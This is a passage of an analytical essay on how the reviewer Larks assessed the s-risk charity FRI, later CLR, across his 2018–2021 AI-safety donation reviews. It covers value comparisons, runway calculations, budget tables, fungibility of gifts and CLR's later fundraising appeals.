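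Both arguments for cooperation rest on its benefits to those who cooperate. They would be less persuasive to someone who was certain of getting away with not cooperating, so "somewhat less worried" seems about right. Larks would have preferred something firmer. In 2018 he wrote that one could trust secret research to "impeccably deontologically moral people", meaning people who keep to moral rules even when breaking them seems to do more good. But he didn't think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard, so his doubts about FRI differed from his doubts about the rest mostly in degree.

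The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued to argue publicly for compromise. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends coordination between AI laboratories, and stable political institutions that make compromise easier. It also accepts that people may reasonably put other work first if they hold moral views on which creating happiness can take priority over reducing s-risks. A group that wanted to impose its values on everyone would have little reason to write this, although public statements are weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency.

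### Values and research quality

Larks's complaint that Sotala and Gloor dwelt too much on suffering was mostly about values, but it has some merit where they compare the severity of s-risks with that of extinction. That comparison depends partly on how much a happy future would have been worth, so a reader who values happiness more than they do could accept all their facts and still disagree.

A donor can separate the two questions with invented numbers. In this example, a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. An s-risk that comes true is worth −100 if suffering and happiness count equally, or −1,000 if suffering counts ten times as much. The table shows what three projects would achieve, in units per million.

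| Project | Equal weight | Suffering × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns extinction into a good future, with a chance of 2 in a million | 200 | 200 |
| Turns an s-risk into a good future, with a chance of 1 in a million | 200 | 1,100 |
| The same, with a chance of 0.1 in a million | 20 | 110 |

If s-risk work has a 1 in a million chance of success, a donor who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering has no preference between it and the extinction project, while a suffering-focused donor strongly prefers the s-risk work. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, both should fund the extinction project. The choice can therefore depend as much on the probabilities as on the donor's ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but also that an extra donation may do more good there because so few people work on them.

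CLR also argues that preventing extreme suffering is a fairly safe choice for donors who are unsure of their values, because nearly all moral views agree that such suffering is bad, even though they disagree about what makes a future good. The usual reply is that humanity should first make sure it survives, and then take its time to work out what matters. CLR answers that s-risks tend to arise in futures where human values have already lost control, so humanity could survive and still be unable to act on what it decides. This is again mostly a disagreement about facts, and a donor can take a side without settling Ord's argument.

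Much of CLR's research is useful even to donors who accept none of its ethics. An AI arms race that ends in war, or a sadistic dictator with control of advanced AI, would be a disaster on almost any view. The value of other work depends more on the donor's ethics. For example, an AI design that makes failures less cruel without making them less likely would matter a great deal to CLR but much less to someone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

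## Finances, focus and the decision where to give

Larks judged how urgently a charity needed money by its runway, the number of years it could keep going on its reserves. In 2018 he calculated this as

runway = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for that year).

From 2019 Larks stopped deducting promised funding from the budget and divided reserves by the whole budget. For a charity with $1 million in the bank, a budget of $1 million and a promise of $500,000 a year, this reduces the calculated runway from two years to one. Several organisations sent him more elaborate calculations, but he wanted one that he could apply to everybody, and he called its results "suggestive only".

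### Why Larks distrusted large reserves

Charities like reserves because they don't want to close if a few donors lose interest. Larks thought the money could usually do more good if spent now, and that future donations could pay for future work. He also worried that a charity with large reserves might "go rogue", since it no longer had to convince donors of its value. In 2018 he was therefore sceptical of charities that asked for money to extend their runway beyond a year. From 2019 he raised the limit to about 18 months, and conceded that a charity has more reason to be cautious than a company with a product to sell.

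In 2018 Larks also described what happens if donors and charities disagree about the right level of reserves. Suppose a charity has $1 million and spends $1 million a year. It wants two years of runway, but donors think one is enough. The charity halves its budget to make the money last. Donors now think it needs only $500,000, so they stop giving until its reserves fall to that amount, and then it cuts its budget again. Eventually it spends nothing, and the donations have all gone to groups that turn money into research faster.

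Larks thought this was a good outcome. It would be if research groups could expand and shrink without difficulty, but a researcher considering a move abroad for a job will want to know whether the group will still be able to pay their salary in two years.

In 2018, FRI had 1.5 years of runway, half a year more than Larks thought necessary. By the standard he used a year later, that would have been about right.

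### What the organisation planned and what it spent

| Edition | Spending | Next year's plan | Reserves | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (EAF) | Not given | $925,000 | Not given | About 1.5 years |
| 2019 (EAF) | $836,622 in 2018; $1,125,000 in 2019 | $995,000 | $1,430,000 | 1.4 years |
| 2020 (CLR) | About $1.4 million in 2019; $1.1 million in 2020 | $1.8 million | $950,000 | 0.6 years |
| 2021 (CLR) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

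Larks's figure for the organisation's 2019 spending rose from a planned $925,000 to an estimated $1,125,000 at the end of that year, and then to about $1.4 million a year later, roughly 50% over the plan. He attributed the last increase to exchange rates and some unexpected costs, especially for travel and the move to Britain. The Effective Altruism Foundation said it had moved to London to attract and keep staff, and to work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford. Spending in 2020 was closer to plan, at about 11% over.

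The overspending matters because the runway was calculated from the budget. A runway of 1.5 years on a budget of $925,000 implies reserves of about $1.39 million, which would have lasted almost exactly one year at the rate EAF spent in 2019. By Larks's standard, the institute therefore had about the right reserves in 2018, although nobody could have known this from the plan.

By the end of 2020 CLR's finances were clearly worse. If the figures are comparable, it started the year with $1,430,000, spent $1.1 million and finished with $950,000, so it must have taken in about $620,000, little more than half of what it spent. This estimate is rough because the starting figure includes pledges and covers the whole of EAF. CLR planned to increase its spending by more than 60% in 2021, and had just hired four full-time researchers, a research engineer and a part-time member of staff.

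The runway Larks printed for 2020 doesn't quite match his figures. Dividing $950,000 by $1.8 million gives 0.53, which rounds to 0.5. He may have deducted the 15% of CLR's costs that the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss organisation, had agreed to pay. That would leave CLR $1.53 million to find, giving a runway of 0.62 years, and would mean Larks had gone back to his 2018 formula for this one group. Rounding could also explain the difference, since both figures are approximate. For example, reserves of $970,000 and a budget of $1.75 million would give 0.55. On any of these calculations, CLR had enough money for six or seven months.

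### What a gift would pay for

Larks's second financial worry was that a gift to the organisation for AI research might end up paying for something else. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $800,000 on research and $200,000 on other projects, all from its general funds. A donor then gives $50,000 for research. The foundation can spend that $50,000 on research and move $50,000 of its own money to the other projects, so research still gets $800,000.

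In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation listed FRI alongside community building, fundraising for other charities and research on wild animal suffering. These projects shared an operations team, which also processed donations to more than thirty other organisations. Donors couldn't earmark gifts for FRI, which Larks said had worried him.

In 2018, EAF partly answered this concern by saying that it now did little besides FRI. It added that the wild-animal research was funded by donations given specifically for it. Larks accepted that this would remove the problem, but noticed that several of the wild-animal researchers were still on EAF's team page.

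The assurance about FRI seems to have been somewhat premature. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was shedding projects, and it said in *Our plans for 2019* that it would hand most of its German-speaking community work to other groups. But it also planned to expand its grantmaking that year and to keep raising several million dollars a year for other charities. The Center on Long-Term Risk later dated the change to 2019, when it says it stopped pursuing its many projects other than research on s-risks.

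The grants are one thing a donor might have funded without meaning to. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* describes a new fund for reducing s-risks, with priorities that ranged from decision theory to persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. EAF had promised never to spend the fund's money on itself, but it could put its own money into the fund, and it presented this greater flexibility as a reason to give to EAF. A donor who trusted EAF's judgement might agree, but Larks was judging the institute on its AI papers, so for him the flexibility was a drawback.

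By 2019 this worry had mostly gone. Earmarking would have offered little protection anyway, because the foundation in the example above could spend the donation exactly as the donor asked and still move its own money to other work. A donor is much safer giving to an organisation that does only the work the donor wants to fund.

### The four decisions

Decoded from rot13, Larks's conclusions give these results:

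| Edition | Where Larks planned to give | What he said there about FRI or CLR |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), some individual researchers | "Very interesting work", but adequately funded; also a concern about unilateral action |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, Long-Term Future Fund | Nothing |
| 2020 | CHAI, Long-Term Future Fund, probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Nothing |
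| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Nothing |

GCRI is a small American group that studies several kinds of catastrophe. Ought, in San Francisco, worked on breaking hard questions into parts that people can check. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals and small projects that an ordinary donor would probably not hear about.

In 2018, EAF's finances alone might have been reason enough for Larks to give elsewhere. EAF sought $400,000 by year's end, which with its existing reserves would have given it about 1.9 years of runway. A year later it asked for $185,000, with a more ambitious target of $700,000. The smaller sum would have extended its runway from 1.4 years to 1.6, and the larger to 2.1. Larks could reasonably think that other groups needed the money more.

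But a long runway didn't stop Larks from giving to a group whose research he admired. In 2019 CHAI had about 2.2 years of runway, much more than FRI. Larks admitted that this made a gift less urgent, but he gave anyway because he liked CHAI's research and saw few other ways to fund technical work. FRI, by contrast, had led none of the papers that he reviewed that year.

By 2020 CLR was no longer well funded, so the financial objection from 2018 didn't apply. Larks still didn't donate, and he didn't say why. His opinion of CLR's ethics may have contributed, and so may the cost of its research, since he was comparing output with budgets. CLR spent about $1.1 million in 2020 and he reviewed three of its pieces, which comes to about $370,000 each. AI Impacts, a small Californian group that studies the pace of AI progress, spent about $300,000, and he gave separate paragraphs to six of its pieces,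 which comes to about $50,000 each. Larks didn't donate to AI Impacts either, and he never made this comparison himself. It is very crude, because it counts a short blog post as equal to a long report.

CLR's absence from Larks's 2020 conclusion is weak evidence of what he thought of it, because he also left out GCRI and Ought, both of which he had planned to support a year earlier. He seems to have discussed only the groups he was most interested in giving to and a few large ones that readers would expect to see.

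In 2021 he stressed that he was only saying where his own money would go, because of his conflicts of interest. Many of the groups that did the best research, he wrote, were companies or already had the money they needed, and others didn't disclose enough for him to evaluate them. CLR might belong in the last group, as its section has no figures for spending or reserves, but he named nobody. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and said that BERI would probably have been his second choice. (Jonas Vollmer, who had led CLR until 2020, had since moved to EA Funds, the family of funds to which the Long-Term Future Fund belongs.)

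That year Larks also asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and the general suggestion to fund something that seemed short of money came a distant second. Larks named no other organisation in the results, so CLR doesn't appear. He warned that the method favours groups that are well known and socially central, and CLR was neither. The method also records only first choices, so CLR would have received no votes even if every organisation had thought it the third-best place to give.

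### The organisation's own case, and other opinions

In 2018 EAF argued that it was the only organisation specifically dedicated to reducing s-risks, and that donors who shared this priority should give to it. It admitted that it had found few specific projects it was confident would help, and concluded that the money should fund research to find more. This is a sensible argument for a new field, but donors who accept it are paying for work whose use nobody can yet describe.

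EAF was also frank about the odds. It thought very bad futures were about a hundred times less likely than very good ones.

Its second choice among individual organisations was MIRI, which it thought had considerably more room for funding than others in the field. Larks stopped giving to MIRI that same year because MIRI had decided to keep most of its research secret and already had a large budget.

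CLR's finances became much worse a year after Larks's last review. In late 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a shortfall due to "recent events", presumably the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Even so, it had only six months of runway. It set three targets:

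| Target | Amount | Resulting runway |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months |

If $750,000 covered three months of spending, CLR was spending about $3 million a year after the cuts, nearly three times what it had spent in 2020. The higher targets cost more per month because they would also have reversed some of the cuts and, at the stretch level, paid for a slightly larger team. Even the stretch target would have left CLR with less than the 18 months of reserves that Larks had come to accept, so by his measure this was its most urgent appeal yet.

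CLR offered donors several reasons to give besides s-risks. It had helped build up research on cooperation between AI systems, and some of its summer fellows had gone on to work at other AI safety groups. But it said it hadn't shared most of its 2022 research with the people it was meant for. Some of this research was unfinished, and CLR also kept work private because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. Larks had refused to fund MIRI over a similar policy.

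The appeal included comments from people who knew CLR's work. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job and thought it had "occasionally" made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have been more enthusiastic if CLR had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, thought that CLR did the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation. CLR chose which comments to print, so they are likely to be more favourable than average. Soares's comment is the more useful because it includes criticism, which a fundraiser has little reason to make up. It is also close to the view Larks seems to have held, that CLR was doing a worthwhile job with modest success.

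Giving What We Can's *Center on Long-Term Risk* offers little to donors who want a more independent assessment. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, lists CLR among the programmes it supports. It says CLR works on an important problem in a reasonably promising way, but that it has no further information on CLR's cost-effectiveness. Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities itself.

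CLR survived the shortfall. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 target budget, after a year in which Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director. CLR said the money would help it keep its target of 12 months of reserves while it hired up to four researchers and a community coordinator, and paid for computing. Most of the new researchers would run experiments on the personas that AI models adopt. EAF had asked for the same sum in 2018, when its runway was about six months longer and Larks thought it had enough.
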